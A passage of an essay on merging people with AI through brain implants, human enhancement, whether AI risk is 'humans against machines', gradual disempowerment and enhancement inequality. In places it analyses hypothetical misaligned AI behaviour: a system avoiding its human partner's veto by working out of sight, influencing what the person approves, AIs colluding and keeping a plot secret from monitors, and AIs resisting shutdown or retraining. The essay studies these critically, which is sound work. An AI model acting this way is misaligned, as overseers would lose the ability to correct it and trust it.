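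Perhaps people and AI could be joined gradually. Strad, who writes informally about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that an AI system anchored to our thoughts and desires would be tied more strongly to our interests than one we had only programmed, though he also asks whether the connection would give us full control. A more definite version would start with a weak system and have one person correct it constantly as it became more capable. This might well work better than training it all at once. But the alignment would then come from the corrections, which developers already make without implants. They would still have to find out whether the system behaved well in situations where nobody had corrected it.

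A misaligned system would also have a reason to remove its human partner's influence. If a person can veto its plans or change its goals, that power is an obstacle in the same way an off switch is. The system could avoid it without harming anyone, by doing the important work where the person can't see. niplav assumes here that AI systems try to achieve their goals as fully as possible, and a system with more limited aims would have less reason to do this. Engineers could build the machine so that it stops unless the person regularly approves. That would remove the incentive to bypass the person, but it would strengthen the incentive to influence what they approve.

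### Opening the brain to a machine

A device that can write to the brain might give an AI system a new way to influence people. People have long experience of lies and flattery and some defences against them, but niplav argues that the brain has no comparable defences against interference with its neurons. One commenter on *Biological superintelligence* calls this the "Dr. Octopus" problem, after the Spider-Man villain who comes under the control of the AI that runs his mechanical arms.

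Current implants write to the brain too coarsely to change anyone's opinions in this way. But the merger Musk describes would need far more precise writing, because the AI system's answers would have to reach the person. A misaligned system could do more harm through a device that was better at delivering thoughts.

A read-only device, such as Altman said he might want, would avoid this danger. It would also rule out most of what people mean by merging, because the AI's answers would still arrive through a screen or speaker. It might also give the AI system detailed information about how its user reacts, which could make ordinary persuasion more effective. Altman worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). His 2017 complaint about social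 media feeds was also about persuasion that involved no implants.

### Enhancing people so that they can solve alignment

A more promising idea is to make people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares favour this kind of enhancement, but they say on the If Anyone Builds It website that it is no substitute for halting AI research and development.

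Enhanced people could speed up both alignment research and AI development, so the effect on risk depends on which gains more. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. He calls both numbers very uncertain, but they are good enough to illustrate the race between alignment research and AI development.

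Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away at the present pace. If enhancement makes alignment research a times as fast and AI development b times as fast, the risk when superintelligence arrives, in per cent, is:

risk = 50 − 20 × a/b

| Case | Alignment research (a) | AI development (b) | Years until superintelligence | Risk on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 1 | 1 | 20 | 30% |
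| Both gain equally | 2 | 2 | 10 | 30% |
| Alignment gains more | 2 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 23% |
| AI development gains more | 1.5 | 2 | 10 | 35% |
| Alignment gains, and a law holds AI to its present pace | 2 | 1 | 20 | 10% |

If alignment research and AI development both double in speed, superintelligence arrives ten years earlier and the risk stays the same. Enhancement lowers the risk only if it helps alignment more than it helps AI development. Holding AI development back makes a large difference, so it makes sense for Yudkowsky and Soares to support enhancement together with a halt.

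McAleese gives two reasons to expect human enhancement to help alignment more than it helps AI capabilities. Developers can improve AI by trial and error, whereas alignment may require getting something right the first time, which takes foresight and mathematical ability. More intelligent people may also be more likely to see why alignment matters. The first reason is plausible for superintelligence, but researchers now do a lot of alignment work by trial and error on existing models, so the difference may be smaller than he suggests.

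Yudkowsky and Soares mention another way that enhancement could speed up AI. To load knowledge into a brain, scientists would have to learn how the brain stores it. Partial progress on that question might give AI developers useful ideas, and so raise the risk, before there were any enhanced researchers to lower it.

### Whether intelligence brings wisdom

niplav points out that many of the people building advanced AI are already very intelligent. If what they are doing is dangerous enough that they would reject it on reflection, they must lack something other than intelligence, which niplav calls wisdom. Raising everybody's intelligence would then speed up the dangerous work along with the rest.

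niplav also considers the opposite view, that wisdom of this sort is not a separate ability. Perhaps AI developers have simply not spent enough time on the arguments about risk, or have not found them convincing. Enhancement might then help, since more intelligent people could get through more arguments and assess them better.

Neither view takes much account of incentives. A developer may understand the risk and still continue because she expects a competitor to build the same system if she stops. Making her more intelligent would not change what the competitor does. It might help her design an agreement both could accept, but someone would still have to enforce it.

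Who gets enhanced first therefore matters a great deal. niplav thinks BCIs could be very valuable if a company with a strong lead supplied them only to organisations that work on alignment. There is little sign of this so far. Merge Labs, which OpenAI backs, plans to restore patients' lost abilities and then expand into broader enhancement (Padmanabhan, 2026, *OpenAI backs Sam Altman's brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs*). If it succeeds, people who develop AI will probably be among its most eager customers.

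### How much time enhancement would need

Musk told Urban that he chose brain interfaces over genetics because a child takes twenty years to grow up, and "We just don't have that amount of time." That is still a good objection to relying on embryo selection, but brain interfaces may not be much faster. Ramez Naam, a technologist Urban also interviewed, thought that people without disabilities might not start getting implants for 50 years, though he hoped he was wrong.

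From 2016, the software consultancy AE Studio planned to use its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces that would make people intelligent and wise enough to solve problems such as alignment. Its *The Neglected Approaches Approach* explains that the company has since turned to working on alignment directly because AI was advancing so quickly. McAleese likewise thinks that if AI progress is fast, the first enhanced researchers are unlikely to be ready before the first superintelligence.

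The slowdowns of 2026 are much too short to change this. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Raising one generation of selected children would take about 170 six-week delays in a row. OpenAI's pause in September was also for safety and security work on existing systems, and such work can make useful progress in weeks.

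Altman and Brockman's proposed limits could last longer because they have no end date. But they could also loosen as safety methods improved, so developers might not have to wait for people to become more capable. A halt like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want could give enhancement enough time if governments kept it in place for decades. Most of the safety during those decades would come from the halt itself, and enhanced researchers would matter mainly for working out how to end it.

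## Whether AI risk should be framed as humans against machines

Altman treated people and AI as opposing sides when he argued for merging them, and many people who would never merge with a machine share that view. If it is wrong, merging may not end the conflict, because the conflict may not be between people and machines.

Some critics of the humans-against-machines framing deny that there is a real boundary between the two. Others call the fear of AI a prejudice against minds unlike ours. Still others expect the conflict to be between groups of people who all use AI, or expect people to lose their influence without any conflict.

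### Whether there is a real boundary

The feminist theorist Donna Haraway made the best-known case against the boundary between humans and machines in her 1985 essay "A Cyborg Manifesto". She used the cyborg as an image of a world in which the lines between human and animal, and between organism and machine, had broken down. She wanted people to build political alliances on shared aims rather than on a supposed shared nature.

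In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, the biologist Michael Levin asks whether a cyborg with 50 per cent human cells and 50 per cent engineered circuits is alive or a machine. He thinks the question has no answer if we insist on a sharp line between the two, and that engineers will produce more and more beings that raise it. His examples include hybrots, robots partly controlled by living nerve cells.

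Levin proposes that when we call something a machine, we are suggesting which tools to use on it. We can rewire a clock, reset a thermostat's goal, train a dog and reason with a person. Different tools can suit the same body. An orthopaedic surgeon does well to treat a patient as a mechanical structure, but a psychotherapist who did so would be useless.

Levin is probably right that there is no clean line between humans and machines, but there are still clear cases on both sides. His half-and-half cyborg may be impossible to classify, while a newborn baby and a data centre are easy. Hybrids also don't remove the purely artificial systems that most people who fear AI have in mind.

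Levin's own approach gives some support to the division between humans and machines. If categories are tools, we should judge this one by whether it helps. We need to know whether a system is software or a person to estimate how quickly it could multiply, but we learn much less from that fact, perhaps nothing, about whether it can suffer. Levin imagines an eloquent, friendly alien visitor that looks metallic and that other minds may have helped create. It would be rash to conclude from its appearance or origin that how we treat it doesn't matter. His argument therefore works well against using the boundary to decide who deserves moral concern, but less well against using it to think about danger.

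### Whether fear of AI is a prejudice

In a second essay, *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, Levin writes that the "human vs. machine" position encourages people to love only their own kind. He suspects that they hoard compassion because they fear there is not enough for everyone.

The economist Robin Hanson goes further and claims that AIs are family. His argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* runs roughly as follows:

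1. Your "genes", in a broad sense, are whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not in DNA.
3. Developers give AI systems human culture, including humour, friendship, law and a love of liberty. AIs that build further AIs will tend to pass it on.
4. AIs will therefore be our descendants.
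5. Natural selection favours those who favour their descendants, however strange, so it is an evolutionary mistake to fight them.

Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth because space is bigger and its future inhabitants might overpower those who stay. He argues that it makes no sense to take Earth's side against space people before any exist, since they would be some of our own descendants who had moved.

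The last step of the argument is weak, because the fact that evolution favours something doesn't show that we have reason to do it. Natural selection also favours people who have as many surviving children as they can, but a couple who stop at two haven't made a mistake. Even if AIs were our descendants, that wouldn't make them safe. We could care about them and still take precautions, just as parents can love a violent son and still lock away the gun.

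The third step also relies on too optimistic a view of what AIs inherit. Human culture includes fraud and conquest along with friendship and law, and an AI system trained on human writing learns about all of them. Which of these it acts on depends on its training. The comparison with space has the same flaw, because it assumes that people living in space would be much like anyone else. If the designers of the first colony had good evidence that its rulers could bomb Earth and would want to, they would be right to delay the launch until they had fixed this, and the delay would not be prejudice against people who live in space.

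Hanson also relied on a forecast that AIs were at least decades from replacing people on most job tasks. That forecast looks much less reliable given what the strongest systems can now do.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written the most careful response to Hanson. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge of prejudice in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They expect AIs to be more likely to murder people, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
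2. In fact, AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things or to have such values.
3. The extra fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. If that step is false, the extra fear responds to a real difference. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who, unlike you, likes to murder people. If Bob is about to gain a lot of power, you can reasonably try to stop him, and nobody would accuse you of intolerance. Carlsmith also points out that people such as Yudkowsky generally do care whether AIs suffer and don't object to minds made of silicon, but fear what AIs might do.

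Hanson expects AIs to behave about as well as people, for two reasons. Developers will design them to fit into roles that people now fill, so they will think roughly as people do. Laws and social pressure will also restrain them, as they restrain us. Carlsmith finds both reasons under-argued. An AI system's polite handling of insurance claims is little evidence of what it would do if it controlled the insurance company. Laws restrain a would-be murderer largely because the police can overpower him, so they might not restrain AIs that held most of the physical power.

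Hanson also argues that human values have changed enormously, mainly through competition and accident rather than people reasoning their way to better ones. He says this will continue even without AI, so our distant descendants may have values that seem as alien to us as any machine's. Carlsmith replies that if this is true, it gives us a reason to worry about future humans too, not a reason to relax about AIs.

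Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't control our values. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad to have been created with the values they have. Beings who loved suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing, but that wouldn't be a reason to create them. A better test is whether the Greeks would have been glad about our values if they had thought them through. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps he would have welcomed its abolition if someone had persuaded him that it was wrong. This doesn't help Hanson much, because he denies that reasoning produced most of the change in values.

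Hanson therefore hasn't shown that the fear of AI is mere prejudice, but he has identified the uncomfortable fact that aligning an AI system means shaping what another agent wants so that it suits us. Carlsmith thinks people who work on alignment should feel uneasy about this, and notes that present training methods raise more serious worries about brainwashing than creating a mind from scratch would. If AIs turn out to have interests of their own, we could wrong them while protecting ourselves, and someone who thinks only of a war between two sides is likely to overlook this.

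### Whether AIs would act together

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks it leaves out an important part of Hanson's view, that AIs would not form a single side. Smart people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, partly because they don't think of themselves as a group and have little to gain from joining one. The commenter expects the same of AIs, so their conflicts would have humans and AIs on both sides.

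This matters because many stories of an AI takeover treat thousands of systems as one agent. If they are separate agents, a plot becomes risky. Each system that hears about it might object and report it. Suppose that each has a probability p of doing so, independently of the others. With n systems in the plot, the chance that it stays secret is:

chance of secrecy = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each system independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a plot, a plot among 100 systems stays secret about 37 per cent of the time, and one among 500 less than 1 per cent.

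This result depends on each participant deciding independently. Developers often run many copies of one model, and copies with the same training will tend to make the same choice. If they all made the same choice, the 1 per cent chance of exposure would apply once to the whole group, and the plot would have a 99 per cent chance of staying secret however many copies joined. Real systems would probably fall between full independence and identical choices, because copies receive different instructions and information. Developers therefore have a reason to monitor AI systems with differently trained models rather than more copies of the same one.

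The comparison with smart people is also weak because smart people have no common grievance against the rest of us and depend on us for food, company and children. AI systems with quite different goals might all want to prevent people from switching them off or retraining them. Such a shared interest can be enough for a temporary alliance, as it often is in human wars.

Even if AIs never cooperated, people would not necessarily be safe. Civilians caught between two armies get little protection from the armies' hatred of each other. Another commenter similarly argues that, without many reliably aligned AIs, the alternatives to a united front may look much the same to us as a united front would. Hanson's point about coalitions is therefore good news mainly if some AIs are on our side. In that case "humans against machines" would be a poor description, because we would be relying on some machines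 to protect us from others.

### Losing influence without a battle

Many of the conflicts that people expect would have humans and machines on both sides. Two governments might fight each other with AI weapons, or a small group might use AI to seize power in its own country. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mentions recent scenarios in which the United States and China come into conflict over AI. An American general in such a war would have more to fear from a Chinese officer with a good AI system than from his own AI system, as long as it followed his orders.

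Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that doesn't require an enemy. They observe that economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because the economy and the state need people to do the work. If machines do the work instead, firms and governments will have less reason to care what people want.

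In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want wages, and because the customer earned a wage too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI, unlike earlier machines, might replace people across nearly all intellectual work. People still decided what to calculate when a calculator did the arithmetic, but AI can increasingly do both.

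People could grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose that workers receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces each year. If AI raises output to 1,000 units and workers receive 100, their income rises by two thirds, but they direct only a tenth of the economy's income instead of more than half.

If workers' share fell to 3 per cent, they would receive 30 units, half of what they started with. Even with 100 units, they could become poorer if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy. If necessities cost three times as much, 100 units would buy only what 33 did before. Kulveit and colleagues call it absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. People might escape it by owning stock in AI companies or receiving government payments, but the payments would depend on a government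 that no longer needed their taxes.

They identify four pressures that push firms in this direction:

- *Competition.* A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't.
- *Scale.* A person takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas an AI system can run on as many computers as its owner can pay for.
- *Regulation.* Employers must respect minimum wages and safety rules and pay social security contributions for people, but they face few such costs for AI.
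- *Anticipation.* If people expect AI to take over a profession, they stop training for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

Losses in one area then make losses in others harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws and attitudes help them replace more workers.

The paper's most important claim is that aligning individual AI systems would not prevent this. Suppose that every system does exactly what its owner wants. A factory owner's system cuts the wage bill, a finance minister's system raises revenue from data centres, and a media company's system keeps people watching. No machine has rebelled, but the factory owner no longer has to worry about strikes, and the minister no longer has to worry much about citizens who pay little tax.

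Jedlička's main objection to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is that nobody in it fights back. The scenario includes many feedback loops, but in his view they all make matters worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, organise and change its course. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to the technology itself. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could produce strikes, new political parties or violent conflict long before the AI arrived. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity".

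He is right that a slide into powerlessness with no serious opposition is unlikely. Altman and Brockman have already called for limits on AI in response to AI that nobody has built. But Kulveit and colleagues considered the possibility that people would notice and coordinate, and replied that the companies gaining from the change would use their growing wealth to resist. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Workers can strike effectively while firms still need them, and voters have more influence while governments still need their taxes and military service. Opposition that could succeed easily early on might achieve nothing twenty years later, and unfortunately people tend to organise only after they have been harmed.

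Jedlička's point about belief also applies to the slogan of humans against machines. The slogan might help rival countries cooperate by giving them a common opponent, but it might equally help the owners of AI if people blamed the machines for the owners' decisions.

### The risk argument without species

If the division between humans and machines causes so much trouble, we can try to state the danger without it:

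1. Some agent or group may gain decisive power, meaning enough to get its way even if everyone else opposed it together.
2. Its aims may conflict with the interests of others.
3. It would then have reason to use its power against those interests, and nobody could stop it.
4. Because nobody could stop it, the loss could be permanent.

"Others" means anyone with interests, which could include animals and perhaps some AI systems. The table compares this version with the older one in four cases.

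| Who holds decisive power | Humans against machines | The restated argument |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system aligned with everyone it affects | Dangerous, because a machine is in charge | No hostile aims, but nobody could correct a mistake |
| A misaligned AI system | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| An uploaded tyrant | Unclear, because a human mind runs on a computer | Dangerous |
| An enhanced elite with obedient AI | Safe, because humans are in charge | Dangerous to everyone outside the elite |

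The restated argument is most reassuring for an aligned AI system, since its second premise is false in that case. But most of the reassurance depends on knowing that the premise is false. People could be wrong about the system's aims, or the aims could change, and then it would be too late to do anything. So it is reasonable to object to any agent having decisive power, even one that seems kind. People have long had the same reason to object to benevolent dictators.

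The two versions lead to the same conclusion about a misaligned system, which helps explain why the older one has lasted. If misaligned AI were the only danger, it would hardly matter which we used.

The uploaded tyrant was once human but now runs on a machine. Anyone who frames the risk as humans against machines must first decide which side the tyrant is on, and that could mean settling the disputes about personal identity. The restated argument makes this unnecessary, because his victims would suffer equally whether he was the original dictator or only a copy who believed he was. Uploading would also make him more dangerous, because most tyrannies weaken when the tyrant dies, and software does not age. In the Truthdig article *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines immortal autocrats torturing digital people forever, which would be possible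 because the victims wouldn't age either.

The older framing does the most harm in the last case. An elite whose AI obeys it perfectly is not in conflict with machines, so a person who watches only for a machine rebellion would see nothing wrong. Better alignment could increase this danger if it meant only that AI systems did what their owners told them. For example, an obedient AI army would follow an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

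However, the restated argument is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, in which no agent or group has to gain decisive power. Every firm may face strong competitors and every government may face rivals, yet ordinary people can end up with no influence over any of them. To include this case, the first premise would have to cover a system of institutions that people can no longer steer, even though nobody designed it to harm them. That makes the argument less tidy, because a system of institutions doesn't have aims as a tyrant does, but the danger is too serious to leave out.

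### What is lost by ignoring the difference

An argument that treats a tyrant and an AI system alike can hide two differences between them.

One difference is how quickly AI systems can be copied. A tyrant who wants a thousand more loyal officers must find and train them, and some will prove disloyal, whereas an AI system needs only more computers to copy itself. If it started with 1,000 copies and doubled the number every month, it would have over a million after ten months. A human population that grows by 1 per cent a year takes about 70 years to double. The supply of chips and electricity would limit the AI system's growth, but much less than the need to raise children limits human population growth.

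The other difference is in goals. Human tyrants usually want subjects who work for them, fight for them and admire them. Tyrants also need food, clean water and breathable air. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst past regimes relied on people, so those people kept some influence, and the regimes collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. An AI system might pursue a goal unconnected to human life. It would then have no reason to keep anyone alive, or to stop its factories from making the air unbreathable. A tyrant is therefore more likely to leave survivors, though he might also be more likely to be deliberately cruel.

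These differences affect what we should do. Societies have centuries of experience using courts, elections and a free press to protect themselves against people who want power, but no comparable experience with an agent that can copy itself or that wants something no human has ever wanted. Finding out what an AI system is pursuing is a research problem with no close equivalent in politics.

Neither difference exactly separates humans from machines. An uploaded tyrant could also copy himself and staff his secret police with the copies, who would agree with him about nearly everything. A human elite with obedient AI could run millions of copies of it and would no longer depend on workers or soldiers. It is therefore more useful to ask how quickly an agent can multiply, whom it depends on and what it wants than whether it is a human or a machine. Whether an agent is a machine is good evidence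 about how quickly it can multiply, moderately good evidence about whom it depends on and rather weak evidence about what it wants.

### Whether replacement would be extinction

The human species might matter for its own sake in one remaining question. People disagree about whether it would be a disaster if posthumans or AIs replaced us and went on to do wonderful things.

The most famous quarrel over this framing took place in 2015 between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk described it in April 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). Musk said that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived and called him a "speciesist" (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*).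 Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the word as meaning that Musk cares more about the human species than about an AI that might be sentient.

This is only Musk's account, which he gave in testimony to support his claim that he had founded OpenAI for good motives. The jury later rejected his case, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In the same testimony, Musk said the goal of Neuralink was "AI-human symbiosis", so his loyalty to the human species seems to allow for changing it considerably.

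In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) distinguishes two ways for a species to go extinct. It can die out and leave nothing behind, or it can change so much that it no longer counts as the same species. He also distinguishes extinction from existential disaster, which either annihilates "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduces its potential for desirable development. He had already defined existential risk in nearly the same words in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*.

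This definition doesn't mention humans. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives one reason to avoid a definition that does. Humanity will go extinct eventually whatever we do, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction is catastrophic only if it comes too early. The table shows how much extinction and existential disaster can differ.

| Outcome | Does the human species end? | Is it an existential disaster on Bostrom's definition? |
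|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 95 per cent of people and the rest rebuild | No | No |
| A tyrant rules everyone permanently and prevents all progress | No | Yes |
| People choose to become posthumans, who flourish | Yes, by changing into something else | No |
| An AI system kills everyone and fills the galaxy with paperclips | Yes | Yes, because nothing desirable can follow |
| AIs kill everyone and then flourish | Yes | Perhaps not |

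The paperclip case fits Bostrom's definition because of the word "desirable". The AI system came from Earth and is intelligent, so Earth-originating intelligent life has arguably not ended. The outcome counts as a disaster because a galaxy of paperclips has no value. The definition therefore doesn't settle the quarrel between Musk and Page, who could both accept it and still disagree about which futures are desirable.

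In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to work out what would make a future without humans desirable. In his optimistic scenario, AIs are like people but smarter, some humans merge with them, and the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy together. They would still have art and philosophy, though these would be beyond us, and they would remember us fondly. In his pessimistic scenario, a paperclip maximiser that isn't conscious kills everyone and erases all record of us. He expects the default outcome to be somewhere between the two.

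Alexander would want to know whether our successors were conscious, because if they weren't, their success might be worth nothing to anyone. He would also be happier if they were distinct individuals rather than a single mind, and if they cared about art and curiosity for their own sake. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to help it make paperclips, but it would have no reason to make music. He doubts that merging would produce such successors. He compares it to implanting swords in people's arms, which surgeons could do but nobody wants, because a sword is more useful in the hand.

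Then he considers a case in which the successors pass every test. An alien fleet is on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, distinct individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than we are. Alexander thinks we should still defend ourselves if we can, and that even Page would probably agree. This wouldn't make us speciesist, any more than Native Americans were racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, and a killer's later achievements don't cancel those rights, however great they are.

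The alien fleet shows that Bostrom's definition, which considers only the long-term potential of intelligent life, leaves out something we care about. The last outcome in the table may not be an existential disaster, but it includes the murder of everyone alive. We also need to ask how the replacement happened. Every generation of humans replaces the one before it, and we don't normally call this a catastrophe, because the parents live out their lives and choose whether to have children. Replacement by posthumans would be far less objectionable if it met both conditions.

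Torres rejects even a peaceful replacement. In Truthdig, Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for the view that humanity should go extinct by giving way to posthumans, and counts a complete merge as an example. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, accepts technologies such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, which improve human life as it is, but objects to those that would turn us into something else. This distinction is vague, as is the similar one in Huxley's hope for "man remaining man."

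Torres and Bostrom both count transformation into a new species as extinction, but they disagree about whether it is bad. Torres is right that people who promise "survival" through merging should say what would survive. But the accusation that Altman wants humanity to go extinct goes further than the evidence. He said in 2016 that he would love to upload his brain, but he has also counted close friendship with a chatbot as a merge. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". Torres takes this as an attempt to calm the public, which may be correct but is hard to prove.

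There is still some reason to care about humanity as such. A language can disappear without anyone's rights being violated, if its last speakers bring up their children in another language and die peacefully. The children may live better lives than their parents did, but many of us would still regret the loss. Someone could regret the end of the human species in the same way without thinking that humans matter more than other minds. This regret seems reasonable, but it is a much weaker objection than the objection to murder, and it probably doesn't justify forbidding individuals to change themselves.

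The hardest cases are those in which people are neither killed nor free to choose. Suppose a woman gets an implant because she would otherwise lose her job, her daughter replaces more of her brain for the same reason, and after several generations no biological humans remain. Nobody conquered these people, so Alexander's objection to replacement by force doesn't clearly apply. But few would have made these changes if they could have kept their jobs without them. Torres adds that many people might not even get the choice, because those who control the technology would have little reason to share it.

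## How unequal enhancement could distribute power

Torres expects those who control the technology to keep it for themselves. How much power this would give them depends on what enhancement does for the people who have it. Enhancement inequality, a lasting difference in capacity that comes from unequal access to enhancement, can grow out of three kinds of gain:

- *Absolute gains* are worth having whatever other people have. Resistance to malaria is an example.
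- *Positional gains* are worth having only while others lack them. Standing on a box at a concert improves your view until everyone else brings a box.
- *Compounding gains* help their owner to buy further enhancement, so that an early lead grows.

Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, expects many enhancements to bring both absolute and positional gains. If 1,000 applicants for 100 law school places each pay $6,000 for a treatment that adds five points to every score, the school admits the same 100 people and the applicants are $6 million poorer. The treatment may make them all better lawyers or better at something else, so the money isn't entirely wasted, but most of them probably bought it to get in.

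Compounding gains are the most worrying, because they could make a small lead permanent. Embryo selection doesn't compound much at present. If each IQ point raises earnings by 1 per cent, the modest estimate of 2.4 points from ten embryos would bring someone earning $60,000 about $1,400 more a year. Thirty years of this would easily pay to screen the next generation, but spending more would help very little, since going from ten embryos to twenty adds only about half a point. Each generation could add roughly as much as the one before, so the lead would grow steadily rather than accelerating.

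### A genetic upper class

Even a steady gain can add up over centuries. The Princeton geneticist Lee Silver described where it might lead by 2350 in Times Higher Education's *It's not the meek who will inherit* (1998). In his forecast, a tenth of Americans are "GenRich". They carry synthetic genes, and laboratories add more in each generation. They control the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. The rest, called Naturals, do low-paid work and attend state schools that teach only the skills such work requires. A few people still marry into the other class, but 90 per cent of these couples are infertile, and scientists expect the two classes to be separate species by the end of the millennium.

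The date is more plausible than it looks. If a group of families married only one another and chose among ten embryos in every generation, gaining 2.4 points each time, they would be about 31 points ahead after 13 generations, or by about 2350. This optimistically assumes that each round works as well as the last.

Silver's scenario also assumes that the GenRich will mostly marry one another. A child with one selected and one unselected parent inherits, on average, half of the genetic advantage, and if that child also marries an unselected partner, the grandchild inherits a quarter. Silver expects the GenRich to live apart from Naturals and to put pressure on their children not to marry one, but aristocracies have tried this before with mixed success.

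Silver's own evidence weakens his claim about separate species. He points out that breeders turned grey wolves into French poodles and St Bernards within a hundred generations, but those two breeds can still interbreed. He was also too confident about the science. He expected researchers to identify all 100,000 human genes within a decade and work out what each one does within a decade or two after that. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and scientists still can't say how most variants affect a trait like intelligence.

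He was more convincing about national bans. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly because a weapon costs billions and requires materials that governments hold. A reproductive clinic needs only small laboratory equipment and ordinary chemicals, and could operate as a small business anywhere in the world. Couples whose own country forbids a procedure could travel to one that allows it. China imprisoned He Jiankui for editing embryos, so a government can punish people within its reach, but stopping a determined customer would take an agreement among many governments.

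### Whether equal rights would survive

In his essay *Transhumanism*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) wrote that the first victim of transhumanism "might be equality". Americans declared in 1776 that all men are created equal, but left out women and black people, and their most serious political fights since have been over who counts as fully human. Rich societies slowly accepted that being human is enough for political and legal equality. Fukuyama argues that they could do so because they believed that all people share an essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence, and he asks what rights enhanced people would then claim and what rights those left behind would keep. He thinks the threat is worse for people in the poorest countries, who will probably not be able to get the technology.

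Fukuyama doesn't explain what the essence consists of, and his description of it causes a problem for his argument. People already differ greatly in intelligence, yet a physicist and someone who never learned to read have the same right to vote. If the essence outweighs those differences, it isn't clear why somewhat larger ones should outweigh it.

His worry is stronger as a forecast about politics. The men of 1776 denied rights to other people because of imaginary or irrelevant differences, so their successors might deny rights even more readily because of a difference that a test could measure. An enhanced minority could also sound reasonable if it proposed extra votes for itself. Even John Stuart Mill, who campaigned for votes for women, proposed in 1861 that better-educated people should have more votes than others.

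According to Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks critics of enhancement assume that its benefits go mainly to the people who enhance themselves. He calls this the Personal Goods Assumption. In reply, he argues that enhancements could make people more productive, and that others would share in the results. If a researcher with a better memory finds a new antibiotic, unenhanced patients can take it too.

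In RealClearMarkets' *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement* (2012), Buchanan treats literacy and numeracy as earlier enhancements. Reading is nearly the opposite of a positional good, because it is more useful when other people can write to you. A government that taxes productive citizens also has a reason to pay for whatever makes them productive, as it does with schools. But Buchanan doesn't expect enhancements to reach everyone without help. *Biomedical Enhancement and Social Development* (2016) describes his plan, which combines intellectual property rules, government action to give the poor access, and an international organisation to spread new enhancements from the West to poor countries. Jefferson and colleagues add that some enhancements might make people better citizens and so improve political life directly.

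This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that one person's gain from enhancement must be another's loss. It is weaker on timing, because literacy took many centuries to reach most people, and in the meantime priests and officials who could read had power over those who couldn't. The reply also depends on governments needing productive citizens. If AI systems come to do most of the work, as in the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a government would have much less reason to pay for cleverer workers.

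### Enhancements that go out of date

In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), Sparrow raises a different objection, which applies even if everybody can afford enhancement. He argues that steady progress would make every enhanced child obsolete. Children conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 would have better ones still.

Sparrow thinks that many enhancements, unlike phones, would be impossible to replace. Parents can choose or edit an embryo only once. Brain implants may work well only if surgeons fit them in early childhood, while the brain is still adaptable, which is why audiologists recommend early cochlear implants for children who are born deaf. In adults, scar tissue from one operation may rule out the next device. Cost is another obstacle, and public funding wouldn't easily remove it, because a government would have to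 re-equip the entire population every few years to keep everyone equal.

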